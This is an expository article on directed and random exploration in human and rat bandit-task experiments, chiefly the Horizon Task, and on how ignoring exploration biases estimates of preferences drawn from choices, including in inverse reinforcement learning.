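# Directed and random exploration in human choice, and how it misleads preference inference

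## Bandit tasks, exploration and inferring preferences from choices

On the second evening of a three-month stay in a new town, a visitor orders noodle soup and likes it. Two evenings later, at the same restaurant, the visitor orders grilled eel, which they have never tasted, instead of the soup. They may expect the eel to be slightly worse than the soup, but trying it will help them decide whether to order it again during the rest of their stay. An observer, who might be a friend, a market researcher or the restaurant's recommendation software, nevertheless records the order as a liking for eel.

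Preference inference means estimating what people want from what they choose. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all do it, and most of their methods assume that people already know what the options are worth. But people who are still learning this make some choices to gather information, and they also choose more randomly when they have time left to use what they learn.

### The bandit task

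The usual model of choosing while learning is the bandit task, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player chooses repeatedly between several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random payoff around an average the player doesn't know, and the player sees only the payoff of the arm just chosen. In the formal version in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a single random draw before play begins sets the payoff distribution of every arm. The player then tries to maximize the total payoff or, equivalently, to minimize regret, which is the gap between the average payoff of the best arm and that of the chosen arm, added up over all rounds. If eel would give the visitor 70 points of enjoyment on average and soup 60, every soup dinner adds 10 points of regret, but the visitor can't learn this without trying the eel.

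Exploitation means choosing the option that currently looks best, while exploration means choosing in a way that can provide information. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, illustrate the conflict between them with a newcomer to a city who has found a favourite restaurant. Someone who tries other restaurants too often misses meals they would reliably enjoy, but someone who tries too few may never find a better place.

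The value of exploration depends on the horizon, the number of choices left. Suppose the soup is worth 60 points for certain, and the eel is equally likely to be worth 40 or 70. The eel's expected value is 55, so on the last evening of the stay soup is the better order by 5 points. With *n* dinners left, however, the visitor can taste the eel once and then order whichever dish is better. Each later dinner is worth 70 points if the eel is good and 60 if it is not, or 65 on average. This plan has an expected total of 55 + 65(*n* − 1) points, against 60*n* for soup every night. Tasting the eel therefore gains 5*n* − 10 points on average, which is zero with two dinners left, 5 with three, and 390 with eighty. Early in a long stay, a visitor who cares only about enjoying dinner should order the eel, even though they expect to like it less than the soup.

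This example is easy only because one taste removes all the uncertainty. Usually a payoff is noisy evidence, so the best choice now depends on what the player would do after each possible sequence of payoffs. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the exact solution. The player's knowledge is a tally of how often each arm has been chosen and how often it has paid. The computation starts at the last choice, where the player should take the better-looking arm. It finds the value of every possible tally at that point, then of every tally one step earlier, and so on back to the first choice.

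The problem is the number of possible tallies. Two arms that either pay or do not can produce about 4.6 million different tallies within 100 choices, and ten such arms can produce about 3 × 10²². As Niño-Mora explains in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2023), the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of arms.

The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the bandit problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage (quoted in Jacko, 2019, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*). Jacko shows that this reputation for difficulty is exaggerated for the smallest case, which has two arms and yes-or-no payoffs. An ordinary computer can find the optimal policy for about 1,000 choices in a few minutes, and for about 4,000 in a few days.

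For larger problems, John Gittins and David Jones proved in the 1970s that one can compute a single number for each arm separately, now called the Gittins index, and that always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. The proof requires an endless sequence of choices in which later payoffs count for steadily less, and arms that don't change while unplayed. Choosing restaurants during a three-month stay meets neither condition, because the stay ends and restaurants change their cooks. For arms that change while unplayed, Niño-Mora reports that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which complexity theorists regard as stronger evidence of intractability than the more familiar NP-hardness. So people and most algorithms have to use simpler rules for most realistic problems.

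### Directed and random exploration

One simple rule is to give unfamiliar options a head start. This is directed exploration, a systematic pull towards the option about which more can be learned, and its standard form is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, write it as

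choose the option *k* with the highest *Q*(*k*) + *U*(*k*),

where *Q*(*k*) is the current estimate of the option's payoff and *U*(*k*) is a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of that estimate. A common choice for *U*(*k*) is some multiple of the standard deviation of the player's beliefs. UCB keeps returning to an uncertain option until experience has shrunk its bonus so far that another option scores higher. In the example the eel has an expected value of 55 and a standard deviation of 15, so with a multiple of one it scores 70 against the soup's 60, and the visitor orders eel.

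Another version, UCB1, uses counts instead of beliefs. *Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling* (2019) credits it to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer. The score is the average payoff so far plus *c*√(log *N* / *N*(*k*)), where *N* is the number of choices made so far, *N*(*k*) is the number that went to option *k*, and *c* is a constant that sets the strength of the bonus. Neither formula includes the number of choices left, so a player using UCB with a fixed multiple would order the eel as readily on the last night of the stay as on the fourth. A sensible player therefore has to lower the bonus as the end approaches.

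The alternative is to let chance do some of the exploring. Random exploration is an increase in the variability of choice when learning is worth more, and its best-known form is Thompson sampling, after the biostatistician William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for allocating patients to treatments. The rule has two steps:

draw a value *q*(*k*) for each option from current beliefs about its payoff, then choose the option with the highest *q*(*k*).

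Under Thompson sampling, choices vary widely while beliefs are vague and settle on one option as beliefs sharpen. The visitor's draw for the eel is 40 half the time and 70 half the time, against a steady 60 for the soup, so the visitor orders eel on half of such evenings, which is also the probability that eel is the better dish. Russo and colleagues point out in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) that the rule always picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. In one of their examples with three options, these probabilities are about 82, 0 and 18 per cent. A player who instead made occasional random errors would sometimes try the second option too, and would learn nothing useful from it.

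### From choices back to preferences

An observer has to work backward from what the visitor orders to what the visitor likes. In economics, the classic approach is revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper buys A when B was also affordable, we infer that the shopper prefers A to B. The method doesn't require access to anyone's mind, but it does require consistent choices, so the shopper should not buy B on another day when A is still affordable. A learner, someone still finding out what the options are worth, can easily violate this requirement. If the eel disappoints, the visitor will order soup on the fifth evening from the same menu at the same prices. The visitor's tastes have stayed the same, but the visitor now knows more about eel.

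Revealed preference in this form also yields nothing more than a ranking. To estimate how much more someone likes one thing than another, researchers use the fact that people do not choose the same way every time, and that they waver more when the options are close. The standard tool is the logistic choice rule. Suppose the chooser compares the utilities of two options, *u*(A) and *u*(B), but a random disturbance with a logistic distribution gets added to the difference. Then

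P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*u*(A) − *u*(B)] / σ)).

The decision noise σ is the scale of the curve, in the same units as the utilities. Many papers instead report the standard deviation of the disturbance, which is 1.81 times as large. For more than two options the rule becomes the softmax, in which each option's probability is proportional to exp(*u*/σ). The psychologist Duncan Luce derived this form in 1959 from the axiom that adding a third option should leave the odds between the first two unchanged. As σ approaches zero, the chooser always takes the best option, and as σ grows without limit, all options become equally likely.

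Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of actions. It infers a reward function, which assigns a payoff to each situation and action, from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for good behaviour under a given reward function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat the inverse problem as statistical inference. Their observer knows how the environment responds to actions and sees what the agent does, but never sees the rewards. In the simplest version, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(η*Q*), where *Q* is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and η is the inverse of the noise, 1/σ. The observer starts with a prior over reward functions and raises the probability of those that make the observed actions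 likely.

Because *Q* includes future rewards, this method can explain a long walk down a dull street to a good restaurant, but not an order of eel placed to find out whether one likes it. The agent in the model acts as if it already knew its own reward function, so tasting eel has no value as information. Under this model, the visitor must have ordered eel either because they like it or by mistake.

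Chan and colleagues point out that most preference learning, including the kind behind personalised news feeds and film recommendations, assumes that people are noisily optimal and that their preferences stay fixed. A noisily optimal chooser knows what the options are worth and departs from the best one only by random error. In their example, a robot helps someone organise a desk. If the person is trying out arrangements to see what works, a robot that treats every arrangement as a favourite will learn the wrong preferences. They contrast this with the inverse bandit problem, in which the observer sees only which arms a learner pulls and has to infer how rewarding each arm is. The learner's pattern of choices shifts as it learns, so the pulls are not repeated samples from one fixed pattern.

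Even with a chooser who has nothing left to learn, choices alone leave something open. Rearranging the logistic rule gives

log[P(A) / P(B)] = [*u*(A) − *u*(B)] / σ.

The observer can measure only the left-hand side. Suppose a regular customer who knows both dishes orders soup on 73 evenings out of 100. The log-odds are almost exactly 1, so the customer's liking for soup exceeds the liking for eel by one unit of noise. That could be 5 points with a noise of 5, or 20 points with a noise of 20. Adding the same amount to both utilities makes no difference either. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's softmax formula has the same ambiguity because it multiplies η by *Q*, so doubling η and halving every *Q* leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. They put a prior on η, which is a reasonable way to make the estimation possible, but the scale of the estimated utilities then comes partly from the prior.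 Other researchers set σ to 1.

For one person in stable circumstances this is mostly harmless, because it preserves the ranking of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. It matters when the noise changes. If someone starts choosing more erratically, an observer who holds σ fixed will conclude that the person now values the options more equally, even though the person may care about the difference as much as before.

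For a learner the two difficulties combine. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, set out the parts of a choice between two options in one line:

Δ*Q* = Δ*R* + *A*Δ*I* + *b* + *n*.

The chooser takes the first option if Δ*Q* is above zero and the second otherwise. Δ*R* is the difference between the options' average payoffs so far. Δ*I* is +1 if the first option is more informative, −1 if the second is, and 0 if they are equally informative. *A* is the information bonus, the number of points the chooser in effect adds to the more informative option's observed average. *b* is a habitual lean to one side, such as towards the option on the right, and *n* is noise with scale σ. In a graph of the probability of ordering eel against Δ*R*, directed exploration shifts the curve sideways by *A* points, while random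 exploration flattens it.

The noise term includes whatever the other terms leave out, which need not be random. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids a favourite restaurant after seeing a former partner walk in. The diner has a good reason, but a researcher who does not know about the former partner will record the choice as random error.

A single order of eel has three possible explanations. The visitor may expect to enjoy it 6 points more than the soup. Or they may expect to enjoy it 5 points less, but add a bonus of 15 for what they will learn by tasting it. Or there may be no bonus, and random noise of 8 points outweighed the same 5-point deficit. The observer's record is the same in each case, but the visitor expects to like eel more than soup only in the first. More records of the same kind won't separate expected liking from the value of learning and from noise.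 To do that, the observer needs choices in which the expected payoffs stay the same while the chooser's knowledge of each option or the number of choices left varies.

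## The horizon experiments

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, built choices of this kind into a computer game, the Horizon Task. They recruited 31 Princeton students aged 18 to 24 and analysed the choices of 30. Each student played 320 short games with two slot machines. A machine paid between 1 and 100 points, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points. The averages stayed fixed within a game and changed between games. One machine averaged 40 or 60 points, and the other's average was higher or lower by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points. The students knew that in each game one machine had the higher average, but they had to find out which.

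Every game began with four instructed trials, in which a green square marked the machine the student had to play. In [1 3] games, the student played one machine once and the other three times. In [2 2] games, they played each machine twice. The student then made either one free choice (horizon 1, or H1) or six (horizon 6, or H6). The height of the machines on the screen showed from the start how long the game would last. All earlier payoffs stayed visible, so students didn't have to remember them.

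Suppose that in a [1 3] game the left machine has paid 52 points once, while the right machine has paid 57, 60 and 63, an average of 8 points more. A student with one choice left should play the right machine, since they will have no chance to use what they learn. But the student has seen only four payoffs, and if they had no expectations beforehand, there is still about a 19 per cent chance that the left machine is better. A student with six choices left might discover this by playing the left machine once, and could then keep playing it for the rest of the game.

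### Separating what an option is worth from how well someone knows it

Wilson and colleagues based their main analysis on the first free choice alone, because people who choose freely pick the better machine more often and so learn more about it. After a few free choices, the less familiar machine usually has the lower average too. If a player then switches to it, a researcher can't tell whether they wanted information or made a mistake.

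*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) measured how quickly this problem develops. It reports the correlation, across games, between which machine had the higher average payoff and which one the player had tried more often. The correlation was close to zero at the first free choice, because the instructions had fixed the number of plays regardless of the payoffs, but it became strongly positive soon afterwards.

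The same problem may have misled earlier research. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (Warren, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) discusses a task with four options whose payoffs drifted slowly, in which most participants seemed to avoid uncertain options. The options they knew least about also tended to pay less, so they may have avoided them because they disliked uncertainty or simply because they wanted points.

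Two percentages, both based on the first free choice in each game, measure exploration. In [1 3] games, the percentage is how often people pick the more informative machine, which they have played only once. Directed exploration is the increase in this percentage from H1 to H6. In [2 2] games, the machines are equally informative, so a wish to learn gives no reason to pick the one with the lower observed average. Random exploration is the increase from H1 to H6 in how often people pick it.

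The pull towards the unfamiliar machine makes sense only because players have to choose a machine to learn about it. Nussenbaum (2024) points out that the effect of the horizon on this pull should disappear if players also see what the other machine would have paid. Their choice would then make no difference to what they learn.

These percentages are easy to read but somewhat impure, since a habit of pressing the right-hand key affects them too. Wilson and colleagues therefore also fitted the choice equation from the previous section. Written as a probability, it is

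P(choose right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Δ*R* + *A*Δ*I* + *b*] / σ)).

Here Δ*R* and Δ*I* compare the right machine with the left, and the machine played once counts as more informative. As before, *A* is the information bonus in points, *b* is the bias towards one side and σ is the decision noise. Wilson and colleagues estimated these quantities separately for each student and each type of game. In the formula, every payoff counts equally towards the average, and a gain of 10 points is worth the same whether the machine pays 40 or 60.

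### What the students did

In H6, the students chose the more informative machine half the time when its observed average was 8 points lower. Their information bonus was therefore about 8 points, as large as the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bonus was larger in H6 than in H1 for 25 of the 30 students, and the average increase was statistically significant (*t*(29) = 5.05, *p* < 0.0001).

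A player who used the information optimally would also have a larger bonus in H6 than in H1, but a smaller one than the students had. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimal bonus as 0 points in H1 and 3 points in H6.

Decision noise also rose with the horizon, in 28 of the 30 students, and by about the same amount in [1 3] and [2 2] games. This is harder to explain as good play, because an optimal player has no decision noise. Wilson and colleagues suggest that noise supplements directed exploration and requires little calculation. Working out the right bonus takes a lot of calculation, and some randomness may limit the losses of someone who gets it wrong. They also found that noise fell during H6 games, as fewer choices remained. This is consistent with their suggestion, although value and information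 are confounded in the later choices, a problem the instructed trials were meant to prevent.

Warren and colleagues report noise in points for 22 people who played the task with horizons of 1, 6 and 11. In the [2 2] games played on placebo, noise averaged 4.2 points in H1, 6.4 in H6 and 9.6 in H11. If these figures are the scale σ in the formula above, and there is no bias toward either side, people would choose a machine that trails by 8 points 13 per cent of the time in H1, 22 per cent in H6 and 30 per cent in H11, even though the payoffs are the same. Researchers do not all scale σ in the same way, so the proportional increase is a better guide than the exact number of points.

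Later work by Warren and colleagues also found that the information bonus and the noise rose with the horizon, and Phelps and colleagues found the same in both younger and older adults. The effects are not always as clear as they were at Princeton. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, tested 82 students at the University of Arizona. From H1 to H6, choices of the lower-mean machine rose from 28.8 to 35.5 per cent, and 57 students showed an increase. Choices of the more informative machine rose only from 51.5 to 54.9 per cent, which could have been chance (*p* = 0.084). Only 47 students showed an increase, not many more than the 41 expected by chance. An observer who corrected everyone's choices by a typical information bonus would be wrong about many of these students.

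### What the comparison between horizons leaves out

Comparing H6 with H1 shows what changes when a player has later choices in which to use what they learn. Influences that are the same in both horizons cancel out, including a taste for the unfamiliar or a fear of it, a bias toward one side, accidental key presses and errors in estimating averages. Most of these still affect the H1 figures. An H1 bonus above or below zero can't come from planning ahead within the game, because the game is about to end, but it may reflect an attitude to ambiguity. That attitude may also account for part of the 8-point bonus in H6, so only the part that exceeds the person's own H1 bonus is directed exploration.

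In a version of the task with losses, thirty-four people played one block of games in which every payoff added points and another in which every payoff subtracted points, so the aim was to lose as little as possible. They chose the uncertain machine more often when facing losses, but this shift in the baseline appeared in both H1 and H6. The information bonus and the noise each increased from H1 to H6 by about the same amount for losses as for gains. A researcher who had looked only at H6 would have concluded that losses make people explore more.

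The data from the loss version fit an explanation based on players' expectations better than they fit prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice. In this explanation, players start each game with an expectation and adjust it as they see payoffs, so they stay closer to it after one payoff than after three. Prospect theory instead uses the way people value amounts to explain why they take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains.

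Suppose a player expects 50 points and gives that expectation the weight of one payoff. If both machines have averaged 60 points, the player estimates the machine played once at (60 + 50)/2 = 55 points and the machine played three times at (180 + 50)/4 = 57.5. If both have averaged 40, the estimates are 45 and 42.5. The player leans towards the familiar machine when payoffs are high and the unfamiliar one when they are low, without seeking information in either case. In the experiment, people tended to choose the uncertain machine less often as payoffs improved, for both gains and losses, whereas prospect theory implies the opposite. (For gains alone, the simple percentages showed only a weak trend, with *p* = 0.072.) This account explains the general shift between the two blocks only if players were also pessimistic about unseen gains and optimistic about unseen losses.

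So an information bonus estimated from a single horizon may reflect how rewarding people expect an unfamiliar option to be, rather than how much they value learning about it. For example, a diner might order eel to find out what it is like, or because unfamiliar dishes at that restaurant have usually been good.

The discounting study by Sadeghiyeh and colleagues shows that a change in the baseline can also produce a difference between people. Temporal discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. The students answered 27 questions, such as whether they would prefer $11 today or $30 in a week, and one in four received real money based on one of their answers. In theory, someone who cares little about later rewards should explore less, because exploration can improve only later rewards. The students who discounted more steeply did show less directed exploration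 (a correlation of −0.30), while random exploration was almost unrelated to discounting (0.04).

The theory predicts this effect in H6, where exploring can improve later choices. But discounting was unrelated to how often the students chose the more informative machine in H6 (−0.01), and in H1 the correlation was positive (0.35). Impatient students chose the uncertain machine more often when they had nothing to gain from learning about it, which left less room for an increase in H6. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people also like risk, and that in H6 this offsets their weaker interest in information. That would explain both correlations, but they didn't measure attitudes to risk. Until someone does, the correlation of −0.30 is weak evidence that patience makes people explore.

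The comparison is also limited because it assumes that only exploration differs between the two horizons. Someone who makes a poor first choice in H6 can switch back on the next turn, while in H1 the game is over. People may take less care when they can correct a mistake, which would make their choices more variable whether or not the variability helps them learn. The formula can't rule this out because such carelessness would also increase σ. Wang and Wilson separate the random part of the noise from the rest by having people play the same games again.

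### Changing one kind of exploration without the other

If directed and random exploration were the same tendency, anything that reduced one should also reduce the other. Zajkowski and colleagues tested this in 25 people by using magnetic pulses to inhibit the right frontopolar cortex, an area behind the forehead that earlier studies had linked to exploration. In a separate session, the same people received stimulation at the top of the head as a control.

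Inhibiting the frontopolar cortex made people less likely to choose the more informative machine in H6 but had no detectable effect in H1. The H6 information bonus fell by about 4.8 points, more than half the Princeton students' bonus. Decision noise did not change noticeably in either horizon. If these people had been ordering food, an observer would have seen them shift towards familiar dishes, although they enjoyed every dish as much as before.

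The evidence is less secure for the comparison between horizons than for H6 alone. The bonus may also have fallen in H1, and the gap between the two horizons shrank by only about 3.1 points, with a 94 per cent probability that it shrank at all. Part of the difficulty is the effect of expectations described above. In this version the payoffs from the instructed trials did not stay on the screen, so people had to remember them, and they relied heavily on their expectations and on the most recent payoffs. A higher expected payoff makes the machine played once more attractive in nearly the same way as a larger information bonus, so the two are hard to separate when fitting the model. The fall in the H6 bonus remained whatever Zajkowski and colleagues assumed about expectations, but the apparent fall in H1 might be due entirely to this ambiguity.

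Warren and colleagues tried to change random exploration instead. They gave their 22 participants atomoxetine, a drug for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, in one session and a placebo in another. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Atomoxetine raises the level of norepinephrine, a chemical messenger that affects how strongly brain cells respond to their inputs. According to one theory, high levels make choices more variable, so Warren and colleagues expected more random exploration. They found less. The information bonus stayed about the same, while noise increased less with the horizon than it did on placebo. The average noise in points was:

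| Games and treatment | H1 | H6 | H11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2 2], placebo | 4.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| [2 2], atomoxetine | 4.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| [1 3], placebo | 5.2 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| [1 3], atomoxetine | 6.2 | 7.6 | 8.7 |

In [1 3] games, noise rose by 4.6 points from H1 to H6 on placebo and by only 1.4 points on the drug. In [2 2] games, the rise from H1 to H6 was slightly larger on the drug than on placebo, and the drug reduced the rise only in H11. Some of the overall effect also comes from the baseline, since noise in H1 tended to be higher on the drug (*p* = 0.07). Warren and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the unexpected direction of the effect. Norepinephrine may affect choice differently at low and high levels, atomoxetine may also act through other chemical messengers, or it may strengthen brief bursts of norepinephrine more than the background level.

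Together, the two experiments give fairly good reason to treat the bonus and the noise as separate quantities. The stimulation result is firmer because it went in the direction that Zajkowski and colleagues had grounds to expect. The drug study's finding that the bonus did not change also rests on only 22 people, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

### Older adults

Phelps and colleagues compared 157 older adults with 141 younger ones, each of whom played 144 games. The two groups chose the better machine about equally often (76 and 75 per cent of the time), but they explored differently. Older adults had a smaller information bonus in both H1 and H6. Their bonus still rose with the horizon, and an earlier analysis of some of the same people had found a similar rise in both age groups. So the older adults were less drawn to unfamiliar options in general, but there is little sign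 that they adjusted less to the number of choices left.

Younger and older adults were about equally noisy in H1 games, but noise increased less from H1 to H6 among older adults. As a result, older adults were more accurate than younger adults on the first two free choices of H6 games. An observer who assumed one noise level for everyone would misjudge one of the age groups in H6 games, even if that level were right for both groups in H1 games.

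Choices alone do not show why the noise differs, so Phelps and colleagues also looked at how long people took to decide. They used the drift diffusion model, which describes a decision as a running total of evidence that rises and falls until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each machine. Choices become more random, and the choice curve flatter, if the evidence is weak compared with its noise or if the thresholds are so close together that a chance fluctuation can reach the wrong one. Closer thresholds also make decisions faster, so response times can distinguish the two causes.

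Feng, Wang and colleagues had already used this method with younger adults in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism* (2021). They found that the extra randomness in H6 came mainly from weaker evidence about the payoffs, and only slightly from lower thresholds. Phelps and colleagues found the same in their younger group. Their older adults had higher thresholds than the younger adults in both H1 and H6, and did not lower them in H6. The strength of the older adults' evidence also changed less between H1 and H6. According to the model, if the older adults had used the younger group's thresholds, their noise would have been 19 per cent higher in H1 and 29 per cent higher in H6.

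People may take less care in long games. Younger adults did decide on less evidence in H6, so haste probably accounts for some of their additional noise, but not most of it. The rest seems to have arisen because differences in payoff had less influence on the decision when more choices remained. The model cannot show whether this is a useful strategy or a lapse of attention to the payoffs. The age comparison also calls for caution, because the older adults had about three more years of education on average.

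### Rats and the effect of being told what to try

We might expect an animal that explores sensibly to explore more when it has more choices left. Wang, Gerken and colleagues tested this with rats in a circular arena in *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*. In each game, a rat ran from a home base to one of two feeders, each of which gave a fixed amount of sugar water, between zero and five drops, throughout the game. Blinking lights first guided the rat to one feeder, and then it could choose freely. The rat knew nothing about what the other feeder gave in that game, whereas a player in a [1 3] game has seen one outcome from the less familiar option.

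The rats explored sensibly in other respects. In the first experiment, six rats tried the unknown feeder on 95 per cent of first free choices when the known one had given nothing, and on 28 per cent when it had given five drops. The horizon had no reliable effect, but the rats had played the short and long games on different days. In a second experiment, four rats played both kinds of game in the same session, over 5,587 games. They were less likely to try the unknown feeder with six choices ahead than with one, but their decision noise did not change between the two.

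By contrast, forty students who played a similar computer game with payoffs from 1 to 5 points explored more as the horizon grew. The noise in their choices was low throughout and did not rise reliably with the horizon, but it did in another version with payoffs from 1 to 100 points. In both versions, a machine always gave the same number of points within a game, so players learned its payoff from a single try. Random exploration may therefore depend on a task's payoffs as well as its length, and an estimate of σ from one setting may not apply to another.

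It is unclear why the rats reversed the pattern. One possible explanation is that payoffs change more often when games are short, which gives an animal reason to keep checking its options. To test this, Wang and colleagues let the feeders give random amounts on every visit. The rats then explored the unguided feeder more, but their choices also became noisier, which had not happened in the short games. The researchers conclude that changeable payoffs alone can't explain the reversal. That seems reasonable but not decisive. Only four rats took part, all after long training, and payoffs that can't be learned differ from payoffs that change often.

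In some sessions of the rat experiments, lights guided the rat to a feeder on the first trial, and in others the rat chose its first feeder freely. On the next trial, the guided rats were more likely to try the other feeder, in both short and long games. Perhaps a rat that chooses freely starts with a feeder it already favours from earlier games, and so has less reason to switch. Wang and colleagues knew of no experiment that had made this comparison in people. If people behave the same way, the Horizon Task, which dictates their first four choices, will overstate how readily they try something unfamiliar in ordinary life, where they usually choose freely from the start.

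## How exploration distorts an estimate of what someone likes

In the Horizon Task, researchers know which payoffs a player has seen and how many choices the player has left. A friend who watches the visitor order eel may not know the equivalent facts about the visitor, and a restaurant's record of orders usually omits them. If an observer without this information assumes the visitor is noisily optimal and uses the standard logistic rule, the choice equation from the horizon experiments gives the size and direction of the observer's mistake.

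### The size of the error

Let Δ*R* be the average payoff of the unfamiliar option so far, minus that of the familiar one. A learner with information bonus *A*, decision noise σ and no bias towards either side chooses the unfamiliar option with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ*R* + *A*) / σ)).

The observer assumes that there is no bonus and that the noise has a fixed value, σ₀. They look for the difference in liking, *D*, that would produce the same probability:

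P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*D* / σ₀)).

The two probabilities match when the terms inside the exponentials match, so

*D* = (σ₀/σ)(Δ*R* + *A*).

With enough choices, the observer's estimate settles on *D* instead of Δ*R*. Directed exploration adds *A*, which the observer mistakes for a liking for the unfamiliar option. Random exploration raises σ above σ₀, which shrinks the whole estimate towards indifference.

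In a long record, only the bonus can reverse a ranking. *D* always has the same sign as Δ*R* + *A*, so the observer gets the order wrong whenever the unfamiliar option looks worse by less than *A* points. Noise makes short records less reliable. Suppose someone knows two options equally well and one is 8 points better. The chance that they pick the worse option at least twice in three choices is 4 per cent with a noise of 4 points and 18 per cent with a noise of 8.

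Two examples with invented values and σ₀ = 4 show both errors. In the first, the visitor expects the eel to be 4 points worse than the soup, but the eel gets a bonus of 8 points and the noise is 8. They order eel 62 per cent of the time, and the observer concludes that they like it 2 points *more* than soup. In the second, the visitor knows two dishes equally well and likes one 8 points more. With a noise of 8, they order it 73 per cent of the time, and the observer infers a difference of only 4 points.

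Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022) provide more realistic values in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*. They gave an 80-game version of the Horizon Task to 416 students and other residents of Tucson, Arizona, and estimated an average information bonus of −0.73 points in H1 and 5.53 in H6. The table repeats both examples with these bonuses and the study's noise estimates for each type of game.

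| Example | Bonus | Noise | Actual difference | How often the person chooses the option | Difference the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar option, illustrative | 8 | 8 | −4 | 62% | +2.0 |
| Unfamiliar option, H1 | −0.73 | 4.96 | −4 | 28% | −3.8 |
| Unfamiliar option, H6 | 5.53 | 7.59 | −4 | 55% | +0.8 |
| Equally known options, illustrative | none | 8 | 8 | 73% | 4.0 |
| Equally known options, H1 | none | 4.40 | 8 | 86% | 7.3 |
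| Equally known options, H6 | none | 7.63 | 8 | 74% | 4.2 |

With one choice left, the observer is nearly right in both examples. With six left, the observer thinks the visitor slightly prefers the eel, and estimates only about half of the 8-point difference between the familiar dishes. In the H6 row for the unfamiliar option, the noise shrinks the deficit from 4 points to 2.1 in the observer's estimate, and the bonus adds 2.9 points that don't reflect liking.

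These rows describe an imaginary person with average values, and real people vary widely. The H6 bonus had a standard deviation of 11.3 points. With noise held at its average, someone whose bonus was one standard deviation above the mean would seem to like eel 6.8 points more than soup, and someone one standard deviation below would seem to like it 5.2 points less, although both expect eel to be 4 points worse. Some of this spread is probably estimation error, since each person played only 40 games of each length.

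The choice of σ₀ = 4 is arbitrary. A more careful observer might measure the noise in one-choice (H1) games, where exploring has no use, and apply that figure to longer games. The shrinkage would then depend only on the ratio of H1 noise to H6 noise, so it wouldn't matter that researchers scale σ differently. For equally known options, the ratio is 0.58 in the Tucson data and 0.65 in the placebo sessions of Warren and colleagues. Feng and colleagues report 0.43. With these ratios, the observer would estimate a real difference of 8 points as 4.6, 5.2 or 3.4 points. An observer who instead measured noise in the Tucson H6 games and applied it to H1 games would overestimate the same difference as 13.9 points.

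The two errors sometimes cancel. With the illustrative values, when an unfamiliar option looks 8 points better, the observer correctly infers a difference of 8 points, because the bonus doubles the difference and the noise halves it. The observer overrates unfamiliar options that look worse than that one and underrates those that look better. So someone who checked the method on one very promising new dish might wrongly conclude that it works in general.

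### Predicting choices and knowing preferences

The observer's estimate is wrong as a measure of liking, but it predicts the visitor's choices well as long as nothing changes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes between inferring a reward function to imitate an expert and inferring one to find out what a person wants. The inferred function has to match what the person wants in the second case, but in the first it only has to improve the imitation.

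The difference matters when the observer uses the estimate in a new situation. Under the Tucson values, the visitor orders eel 55 per cent of the time with six choices left, and the observer's estimate of +0.8 points reproduces that figure. If the visitor has learned nothing more about eel by the last evening, the observer will still predict 55 per cent, but the visitor will order it only 28 per cent of the time. An assistant that used the estimate to order for the visitor that evening would pick the dish the visitor expects to enjoy less.

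In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) stress that the logistic rule with fixed noise describes someone's inability to choose the best option reliably, and that it needs a separate assumption about how the person learns. The underlying problem is that the rule was never an account of exploration. Chan and colleagues describe an even simpler version of the usual assumption, in which the person knows the best option and has a small chance of picking another. An observer who believed this would take the option chosen most often to be the best one, which in the first example is the eel.

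### When the errors average out

In the laboratory, the unfamiliar machine is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Suppose a researcher pools all the [1 3] games to find out whether someone likes left-hand machines. If the machines are equally good and the player has the illustrative bonus and noise, the player picks the left machine 73 per cent of the time when it is the unfamiliar one and 27 per cent of the time when it is not. The average is 50 per cent, so the bonus does not bias the estimate.

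The cancellation is less complete if the left machine really is better. With an advantage of 4 points, the two percentages are 82 and 38, which average 60. The observer infers an advantage of 1.6 points, but would have inferred 2 if noise were the only distortion. The bonus no longer favours either machine, but an observer who ignores it will mistake it for extra randomness.

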